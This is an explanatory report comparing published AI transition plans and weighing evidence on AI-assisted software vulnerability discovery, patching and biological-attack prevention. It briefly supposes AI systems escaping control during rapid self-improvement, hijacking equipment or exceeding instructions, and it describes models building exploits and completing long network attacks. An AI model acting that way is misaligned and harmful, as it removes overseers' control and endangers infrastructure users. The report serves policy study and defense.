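# What Published AI Transition Plans Expect Defender AI to Do

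## The four plans and what each means by defense

An AI transition plan is a published proposal for how a country, or the world, should handle the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence. Some plans would let only a few trusted parties control the strongest systems. Others expect that approach to fail, or consider it dangerous even if it works. They assume that ordinary firms, foreign governments and some criminals will eventually have powerful AI too, and they rely heavily on defense, part of which they expect AI to carry out. "Defender AI" here means an AI system that people use to prevent, detect, stop or recover from harm, whether the harm comes from people, states or other AI systems.

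Four terms recur in this debate. Diffusion is the spread of AI capability to many users, firms and states. Nonproliferation is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example by controlling chips, access, or model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, limit it and recover. The offense–defense balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more in a given domain. The same capability can favor different sides in different domains. For example, a program that finds software flaws may help the defenders of a web browser that updates itself constantly, but help the attackers of a water plant that cannot shut down for repairs.

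Four families of plans address the problem: defensive accelerationism, the view of AI as a "normal" technology, strategies for keeping a national lead, and deterrence by threatened sabotage. They make different assumptions about how fast AI will improve and who will end up with it, so they mean quite different things by defense.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, introduced his program of defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in late 2023 in the essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and his belief that delaying it does harm, but he thought AI different enough from other inventions to deserve unusual care. He also disliked most existing plans for providing that care. Unchained, a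 cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes him as complaining that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power."

The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, differential, and democratic. Buterin (2025) gives a working definition in *d/acc*, a follow-up essay published that January. People should build technologies that shift the offense–defense balance toward defense without giving more power to central authorities. He joins the two goals because he thinks decentralized and liberal societies thrive where defense is easy. He expects a war of all against all where defense is hard, followed by rule by the strongest.

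He argues that every part of the formula is necessary. If developers spread technology widely without favoring defense, they create a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking power as a protector and never giving it up. If a central authority runs the defense, that authority may itself be the danger; one of his examples is the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid is airborne. And a society that defends itself by slowing technology down will lose ground to whoever cheats.

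Buterin's d/acc plan sorts defenses into four areas: physical, biological, cyber and information. As he describes it, the plan relies less on Defender AI than on other tools, such as air filtering, open-source vaccines, secure hardware, mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified, and Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on the social network X. He expects AI partly to help build these defenses faster and partly to act as an assistant that belongs to its user. In his sketch of a pandemic in 2042, a personal assistant running on its owner's device reads air-quality data and recommends safer restaurants.

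Buterin thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, could take five years or fifty. Critics from the AI safety community argued that with perhaps three years until human-level AI and three more until superintelligence, there is no time to build all the good things, so somebody must also slow the bad ones. Buterin calls this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay. He responded by proposing two ways to slow AI that he had previously left out. The first is legal liability for harm that AI causes. The second, for use if liability proves too weak, is a hardware mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

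He regards both as stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. So in practice, under d/acc, capabilities still spread almost completely after a delay of some years, and people have until then to put the defenses in place.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Their sense of "normal" includes major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to advise treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They consider superintelligence,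 as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, mostly for reasons outside AI research. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the building of products, and both of these from adoption, which is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. What they call diffusion, the social process by which adoption rises, tends to be slow. The productivity gains from electricity took nearly forty years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. In medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, they point to a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its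 maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They present their forecast as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

Slow adoption does not slow down attackers, who can do harm without reorganizing a company. Kapoor and Narayanan say so in a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson accepts their account of the labor market but rejects their optimism about safety, which is consistent because the arguments are separate. Use of AI may spread over decades while access to it spreads in months. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Their case on misuse therefore rests on the offense–defense balance and on resilience, not on slow adoption.

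Defense, for them, means strengthening the places where attacks land. Schools, hospitals and power grids need security testing that they cannot now afford, and firms that make synthetic DNA need better screening of orders. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast such work with "extraordinary" government intervention, which they define by degrees. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it

- restricts activity because of harms that officials anticipate and nobody has yet demonstrated;
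- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that someone else misuses;
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency declarations.

They are open to some restrictions. They call export controls on chips a modest measure, and they think that testing models before release, if officials do it well, could give defenders time to prepare. But they object to relying on nonproliferation as the main defense. To make it work, a government would have to restrict open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them) and perhaps paid access to capable models. Even then, a single breakthrough that made training cheap could undo it.

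Their proposal for resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they themselves think the US government is bad at all of this. That is a serious gap in a plan whose defenses depend on so many parties, and the proposal includes no easy way around it.

### Keeping a national lead

National-lead strategies propose that one state or alliance stay ahead in AI and use its lead for security. They have no single founding text and differ more than their shared name suggests.

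In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called human-level AI plausible by 2027. He expected superintelligence soon afterwards and thought the US government would end up running the work. He argued that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to slow down at the most dangerous moment. He also wanted AI companies to secure their research secrets immediately, which leaves little room for frontier AI capabilities to spread.

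Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, described a looser plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, keep chips from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority, while offering to share the benefits with countries that joined. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still argued for withholding chips from China, but he also gave considerable attention to dangers within democracies, including abuse of AI by their governments and by AI companies. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is about the speed of the front-runners.

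The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as a race that the United States must win, partly by spreading American technology. It encourages open-weight models and proposes exporting whole packages of American chips, models and applications to allies, while tightening controls on chips bound for adversaries. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to lead, but his guarded national project would share the technology far less widely.

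Buterin objects to Aschenbrenner's version in particular. He summarizes it as a race to a decisive American advantage, after which the United States would essentially force China to accept a limit on how many machines it may run. He thinks this could combine the faults of an arms race with those of centralized power, and that if the world must have limits, it would be better to negotiate ones that bind everybody equally. The objection applies less to a coalition that offers to share what it gains, but it still has some force because the coalition would decide who gets to join.

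### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a rival would intervene in such a race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025. The paper mainly argues against a government crash program to build superintelligence, which the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, had recommended in November 2024. In its account, satellites would easily spot the site, and China would then have to expect either American dominance or an AI that nobody controls. Since either outcome threatens its survival, China would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

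Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by covert hacking if possible and by strikes on datacenters in the extreme case. Hendrycks and colleagues say this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They deny advocating attacks, but they recommend steps to keep the standoff stable. Of the four plans, this one most directly treats defense as making someone else's AI fail.

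*Superintelligence Strategy* takes seriously the possibility of very rapid progress, though it gives no date. Suppose one AI can do world-class AI research at a hundred times human speed, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if this only speeds up research tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. According to the paper, anyone who started such a process at full speed would very probably lose control of it. MAIM may delay this. It is not meant to last for decades, and the hope is that slow development supervised by several states will replace it.

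Threats of this kind work on governments, which have something to lose and usually behave predictably, but they work badly on terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore adds nonproliferation, which has three parts: tracking where advanced chips are, guarding model weights against theft, and building safeguards into AI services so that malicious users cannot exploit them. The remaining element of the strategy, called competitiveness, includes measures such as making chips at home. The paper is only partly a plan for living with diffusion, because it accepts that several great powers will have advanced AI but aims to keep it from terrorists. Its own comparison of policies places it between releasing weaponizable models to everyone and reserving them for one state. It favors a "multipolar regime with responsible states," so the plan depends heavily on which states count as responsible.

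The revised version of 14 April 2025 is clearer than the original on two points. Hendrycks and colleagues now define "rogue actors" as terrorist groups and small pariah states. They also write that nonproliferation is not a permanent answer to malicious use, but is valuable because it gives governments time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. This brings them closer to Kapoor and Narayanan than either side's tone suggests. Both groups would use the time to build resilience, though they disagree about how much time there is.

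### Which technology should spread

Hendrycks and colleagues also offer a rule for deciding how widely a dual-use technology, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful uses, should spread. If it favors defenders, it should spread widely. If it favors attackers, the answer depends on how large the harm could be. They call the question debatable when the harm would stay local, but say governments should limit who has the technology when the harm could scale up to a catastrophe.

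Few people in this debate would reject the rule, but they disagree about the facts that go into it. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that AI is often offense-dominant, and they give two main examples. An engineered pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Infrastructure operators face patch lag, the time between the release of a software fix and its installation, which can last years or even decades when a plant cannot pause or the software's maker has gone out of business. Kapoor and Narayanan reply with an example from software security. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years. Although anyone could download them, they became core tools of defense because defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems.

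Both sides can be right about their own examples. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves exempt frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser. The same tools can find flaws in the browser and the water plant, but the browser gets repairs sooner.

That makes the rule hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may help people defend the one and attack the other. Once the weights are public, nobody can restrict who uses the model, so a government that followed the rule would have to judge the model by its most dangerous use. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend roughly this. They would not publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, but they would let vetted customers use hazardous biological capabilities through a controlled service.

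The balance between offense and defense also changes over time. Buterin's whole program is an attempt to shift it toward defense, and spending on resilience also shifts it that way. A capability that should stay scarce this year might be safe to release once hospitals can patch their systems in days, so someone has to keep reapplying the rule as conditions change.

The plans disagree most sharply about how long scarcity can last in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They note that chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and they cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI has no bottleneck equivalent to uranium, because the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the best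 systems within months.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Controls on chips can restrict who trains the largest models and who runs them in great numbers. They do much less to restrict a model whose weights are already on the internet, because people can copy it without limit and run it on whatever hardware they have. Buterin's position is between the two. He thinks hardware controls are a good way to slow AI but expects them to lose their effect in about five years. His figure is a rule of thumb about computers getting cheaper, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan's few months refers to rivals and open models catching up with the leaders, so the two numbers don't estimate the same thing.

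### Five questions for every plan

The claim that AI will help defenders is hard to check, but asking the same five questions about each plan makes it easier.

1. Which job would the AI do? Finding a flaw in a program, screening an order for DNA and stopping an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions are different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.
2. Which capability does that job require, and has anyone shown that a system has it outside a test?
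3. Who would operate the system? It might be Buterin's citizen with a private assistant, a hospital's two-person computer department or an intelligence agency, and these operators differ enormously in money and skill.
4. Under what legal authority would they act? A company may repair its own servers. Breaking into a stranger's computer to halt an attack is another matter, and so is disabling a foreign datacenter.
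5. Why would the defense be enough? A filter that stops 99 attacks in 100 is excellent against fraud and could be useless against a pathogen that needs to escape only once.

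## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them

Almost every program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read private data, crash the machine or take control of it. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability and a working method of abusing it an exploit. Repairing a vulnerability takes five steps: somebody finds it, somebody confirms that it is real, a programmer writes a fix, the makers of the software release the fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

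An attacker needs only the first step and an exploit, while defenders must complete all five steps, including the last one on every machine. A better tool for finding flaws therefore doesn't automatically help the defense. If AI makes finding flaws ten times faster but doesn't speed up the other steps, both sides learn of more flaws and the repairs arrive no sooner.

### Finding the flaw

Automated tools were good at finding software flaws before language models existed. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would make the program run a particular section of code. Kapoor and Narayanan base much of their optimism about cybersecurity on these tools. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue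 that the world has already adapted to the move from unaided researchers to automated tools, and they ask why language models, which build on those tools, should call for extraordinary measures. They acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, including a period when 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline.

They also argue that defenders have better access to their own systems. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite Google, which added language models to the fuzzing tools it uses on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Defenders do have this advantage with a company's private code, which outsiders can't see, but it is much smaller for open-source software, because an attacker can download the same code and run the same model on it.

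When a fuzzer reports a crash, a specialist has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. Language models now do a good part of that work. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a scan that OpenAI ran in October 2026 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. An automated pipeline using an unreleased model produced 2,300 candidate flaws and reproduced 1,700 of them. It then built 948 working exploits, each of which turns an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 per exploit. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for one exploit of this type.

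The fuzzer precedent is weaker than it first looks. Fuzzers made flaws easy to find, but exploits still took a lot of work to write, which protected many people who were slow to patch.

Contest results are easier to interpret than scan results because the organizers know how many flaws there are to find. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for two years with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Seven teams reached the final with systems that had to find flaws and write patches without human help. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on AI-written repairs, explains that teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. The targets were real open-source projects in which experts had planted flaws modeled on real ones. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, describes three practice rounds before the scored one. During each round, the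 systems could use the internet only to reach approved language models and the resources they needed for setup.

The organizers planted 70 flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems together found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37 percent, as The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports. An average patch took 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152. The numbers of flaws found and patched are combined totals for seven systems, so a defender who ran only one should expect to find and patch fewer.

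The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* counts 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for the Java programs. The lack of C patches matters because operating systems and much industrial software are written in C.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) promised that the tools would be open source for broad adoption. The teams did publish them, but Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* (2026) that all seven were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because each depended on contest cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. A hospital's two-person computer department, for example, could not have used them as released. When the researchers moved the winning system to a framework that runs on ordinary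 machines, it found 10 new flaws in 8 projects. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest by some of its participants, also reports a persistent gap between what the techniques can do and how reliably the systems run.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger and much less controlled. It began on 7 April 2026 and gives selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic held back from general release because of its hacking ability. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries,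 including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that in the first month the partners found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The Firefox browser offers the best comparison over time. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high in severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 in a single version. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it.

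Attackers who get such a model can do more than find individual flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can chain many actions into a complete attack on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Mythos Preview completed one 32-step range in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 by May. According to Anthropic, the institute called it the first model to finish both of its ranges from start to end. The 32-step range had no active defenders to watch for alarms or lock the intruder out, so the runs are good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack but weak evidence of how it would do against a security team.

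### Confirming that it is real

A candidate flaw may be harmless, out of an attacker's reach, or already known, so someone has to check it. For now, people usually do this.

While the partners work on their own code, Anthropic scans open-source projects and publishes the results on a dashboard. Six outside security firms reproduce each candidate flaw they receive, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the project. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as valid, or 94.2 percent. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws.

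A maintainer would probably give a lower figure than 94.2 percent. That figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers will never fix, for example because ordinary users can't reach the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. According to the same article, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, had by early November analyzed 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low-severity ones.

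Severity ratings show a similar gap. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first, so the ratings don't help them choose if nearly everything is marked urgent.

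Cloudflare's team, by contrast, considers the model's rate of false alarms lower than that of human testers. Cloudflare was testing its own systems, so it knew more about how the code was meant to be used than an outside firm would. Kapoor and Narayanan have this kind of knowledge in mind when they talk about defenders' deeper access.

OpenAI's pipeline suggests how AI might take over more of the work of confirming flaws. A working exploit is strong proof that a flaw is real, so a system that builds one has already done much of the confirming. However, attackers could use the same exploit.

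Anthropic now sends many findings straight to maintainers without outside review, and some maintainers ask for everything in bulk. In October it also launched a scanner that maintainers can run themselves. By November, it had made 3,225 direct reports, compared with 1,862 that had gone through outside review. This eases the bottleneck at Anthropic by shifting the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

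### Writing and releasing the fix

The contest showed that AI systems can write patches under controlled conditions, and many Glasswing partners now use them routinely for this. Someone who knows the project still has to judge each patch, because it must remove the flaw without breaking anything that other software depends on. Anthropic promises in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* to attach a candidate patch where it has one, label the patch's origin, and offer help in turning it into a finished fix. It also promises to try to agree on a pace that maintainers can sustain before sending a project a large number of reports. Some maintainers have still asked it to slow down. In May, high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

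Commercial owners fix flaws faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Anthropic's product Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to these firms repairing their own code. Microsoft's monthly release for November 2026 fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of 13 November, compared with about 100 in a typical month of 2025. A company that pays its programmers and controls its own releases can evidently increase its monthly fixes tenfold within a year. A shortage of reviewers seems to limit open-source patching more than the difficulty of writing patches does.

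The Glasswing dashboard shows how the volunteers are coping. Coopersmith (2026) preserved its 22 May figures in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with November's.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
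| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported and not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled from 6 to 12 percent but is still low. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number: maintainers were early in the customary 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some fixes are released without an announcement and so aren't counted, and the people who do the repairs were overloaded. The first reason now explains less, because the 1,596 flaws reported before 22 May were all more than five months past their report date by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to that group, about 60 percent of its flaws would have had none.

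Critics doubt the figures. Garrity found only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger and can't reconcile this with the dashboard's larger number. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and complained that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust it. The true number of repairs could be higher than 629, since Anthropic misses silent ones, and some of the unpatched reports surely describe nothing worth patching. Even so, these adjustments wouldn't turn 12 percent into a large share. The count also excludes the partners' repairs to their own private code.

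### Installing it

After maintainers release a fix, machines remain vulnerable until someone installs it, a delay known as patch lag. Anthropic acknowledges that a flaw it counts as patched may still be open on machines that run the software.

A Linux flaw from October 2026 shows this delay. It let an attacker reach a server over the network without logging in. A researcher at Anthropic reported it, and Claude wrote a working exploit. In mid-October, the kernel's developers released a fix that changed four lines of code. But most servers get their kernel from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which has to prepare its own update, and on 31 October both still listed their systems as vulnerable. Attackers can also use a public fix to find the flaw. Hackaday reports that the researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature and saw someone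 already scanning for it. By 6 November, nobody had reported mass attacks. Administrators who couldn't patch could block the attack with a firewall rule that Red Hat and another distributor had published.

That part of the software world was well staffed, and the delay lasted weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about power grids and water systems, where fixes can take years to install. Besides plants that can't pause, they mention equipment that works only with a particular old version of another program, so installing the fix would break the plant. In the meantime, they write, an attacker could switch large numbers of digital thermostats on and off until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

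AI has done least for this step, and it's hard to see how a better model would change that quickly. A model may shorten an operator's testing before a patch, but it can't give a water company a spare treatment plant to run during the repair. The more useful advice in Anthropic's May update is to use long-established protections, namely stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough logs, which help even if a particular patch arrives late.

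Hendrycks and colleagues add that an attacker needs to find only one overlooked flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. This is nearly true of an old controller connected directly to the internet, but less true of a layered network. OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits work only for someone who already has some access to the machine, and the attack on the British range took 32 steps. Each additional step gives a defender another chance to notice the attack, but many small utilities have no one to do this.

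### When findings outrun repairs

Suppose a group of maintainers can fix 50 flaws a week and receives 20 reports, so it has no backlog. Then a new model arrives and the reports rise to 200 a week. The maintainers fall behind by 150 a week, and after 16 weeks they have 2,400 known, unfixed flaws. If they had doubled their capacity to 100 when the reports rose, they would still have 1,600. If they stay at 50 and new reports stop after week 16, clearing the 2,400 takes another 48 weeks.

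The numbers are invented, but Glasswing's are similar. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers received about 149 reports a week from Anthropic and released about 23 known fixes a week, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew by roughly 126 a week.

Most vulnerabilities are never exploited. Of the roughly 95,000 added to the public catalog in 2026 up to mid-November, only about 200 reached the list of flaws that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, knows attackers have exploited. If defenders could tell in advance which 200 would matter, a backlog of thousands would be little more than a nuisance. This is the best argument for using AI to rank flaws as well as find them, though the severity ratings so far suggest that it isn't ready to rank them alone. The low share also comes from years when exploits were expensive, and attackers who can buy one for the price of a laptop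 may use many more.

Other people may also find a flaw while it waits in a queue. The team behind OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, has seen several cases where AI tools found a security bug and a different researcher then found it independently. The team now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity identified 18 Glasswing findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. During the ten days of OpenAI's kernel scan, other people patched more than 100 Linux flaws of the same general type. Well-meaning people made these discoveries, but an attacker with a similar model could make them too.

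A program contains only so many mistakes, so the surge in reports should eventually end if defenders remove the old ones and check new code before release. Anthropic hopes this will give defenders a durable advantage. But each new generation of models may restart the surge, at least for a while. After Mozilla fixed the flaws one model had found in Firefox, a stronger model found more than ten times as many.

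### What the plans would change

Buterin would rather have fewer flaws to find, and he lists three technologies that he thinks are making much better cybersecurity possible. In formal verification, a programmer writes an exact specification of what the code must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. Sandboxing isolates a program so that a break-in there doesn't spread, as web browsers do with the pages they load. Secure hardware puts the most sensitive operations on a separate chip that the rest of the machine can't tamper with.

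These methods suit a world with patch lag because they remove flaws before anybody finds them. But a proof covers only what the specification mentions, so a mistake in the specification survives. Somebody must also rewrite or re-prove an enormous amount of existing code. AI could reduce this work, and Anthropic lists rebuilding old programs in memory-safe languages among the jobs its model can do. Such languages rule out certain errors by design, including the type behind October's Linux flaw, in which the kernel kept using memory it had already released. Buterin's essay gives no estimate of how much of the world's software could change in this way, or how soon. The oldest industrial systems would probably be the last to change, although they need it most.

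For the final step, he proposes making the owners and operators of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A company that risked paying for a disaster would have a reason to install patches promptly and replace machines that it can't patch. A small water utility might never be able to pay for such a disaster, so the proposal works best on owners who have money.

Kapoor and Narayanan want friendly testers to use AI to attack the systems of hospitals and other poorly defended institutions, then report the flaws they find. They would also extend bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies' products. They call Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. The evidence supports them on organizations that own their code and employ programmers, since Mozilla and Microsoft found and fixed more flaws.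 But a hospital mostly runs software that other companies wrote, so a test may reveal dozens of flaws it can't repair. It can still disconnect a machine or change a setting, but it needs someone on staff to do that. Funding tests without funding that person would mostly produce a longer list of unfixed flaws.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite patch lag as a reason for nonproliferation. Their distinction between Chrome, which can be patched quickly, and a power grid, which can't, has held up well. Better models have led to a great many repairs in Chrome, but nothing comparable has happened in the infrastructure that is slowest to patch. Any extra time gained through restriction would have to go toward fixing that infrastructure, though whether restriction can last long enough to be useful remains unsettled.

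National-lead strategies aim more directly to gain that time. In its launch announcement for Glasswing, Anthropic argues that these capabilities are one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A lead helps with finding and fixing flaws because it gives defenders time to use a capability before attackers have it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If open-source maintainers kept up their pace from May to November, an extra year would bring about 1,200 more fixes, enough for a little over a quarter of the 4,458 reports already waiting.

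## Preventing and limiting biological attacks

Defenders can interrupt a biological attack at four stages. They can keep dangerous know-how and materials from the attacker, detect the outbreak early, slow its spread, and produce vaccines and treatments. Success at one stage can partly make up for failure at another. For example, if a disease barely spreads, a late vaccine matters less. Repairing software is different because a flaw stays open until somebody completes every step of the repair.

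The plans focus on different stages of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan focus on the purchase of materials, while Buterin focuses on detecting pathogens and limiting their spread. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cures to come too late, so they would also restrict the AI models that could teach someone to make a pathogen. Amodei supports work at every stage but expects prevention to provide most of the protection.

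### Keeping know-how from attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an AI adviser could help a group like Aum Shinrikyo do far more damage than the cult did on its own, especially with a contagious disease. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that such attacks have been rare because anyone who can make a dangerous pathogen today is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and a lot to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers at random. A model that could guide an untrained person through the work, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would give that skill to people who do want to kill at random. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most of them may lack the patience or may not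 find disease an appealing weapon. He considers this flimsy protection, partly because organized terrorists are often patient.

Amodei's first defense is safeguards on AI models. Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with biological weapons, and since mid-2025 it has also run a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous output. For some models, the classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. Amodei worries that competitors will drop their classifiers to save money, since nothing requires them to keep them. He would begin with transparency rules for AI companies, and he thinks it may soon be time for a narrower law on bioweapons.

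Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rival states can see a shared interest in such a ban. Vetted virologists would still get access through a controlled service, which could cut off anyone who misused it.

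Someone would have to decide when a model had reached that level. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some models without safeguards already outperform experts on virology benchmarks, which are standardized tests of knowledge and problem-solving. But laboratory work also requires manual skill and judgment that are hard to write down. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested whether a model's good answers help beginners in the laboratory.

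Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, without human guidance. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

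The AI group did better on some smaller measures. A larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each step, for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, though chance could explain the gap. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

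So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to, although they may not measure the same thing. The trial is good evidence that high benchmark scores did not translate directly into laboratory success in 2025, but its models are more than a year old, so it can't show how much a current model would help.

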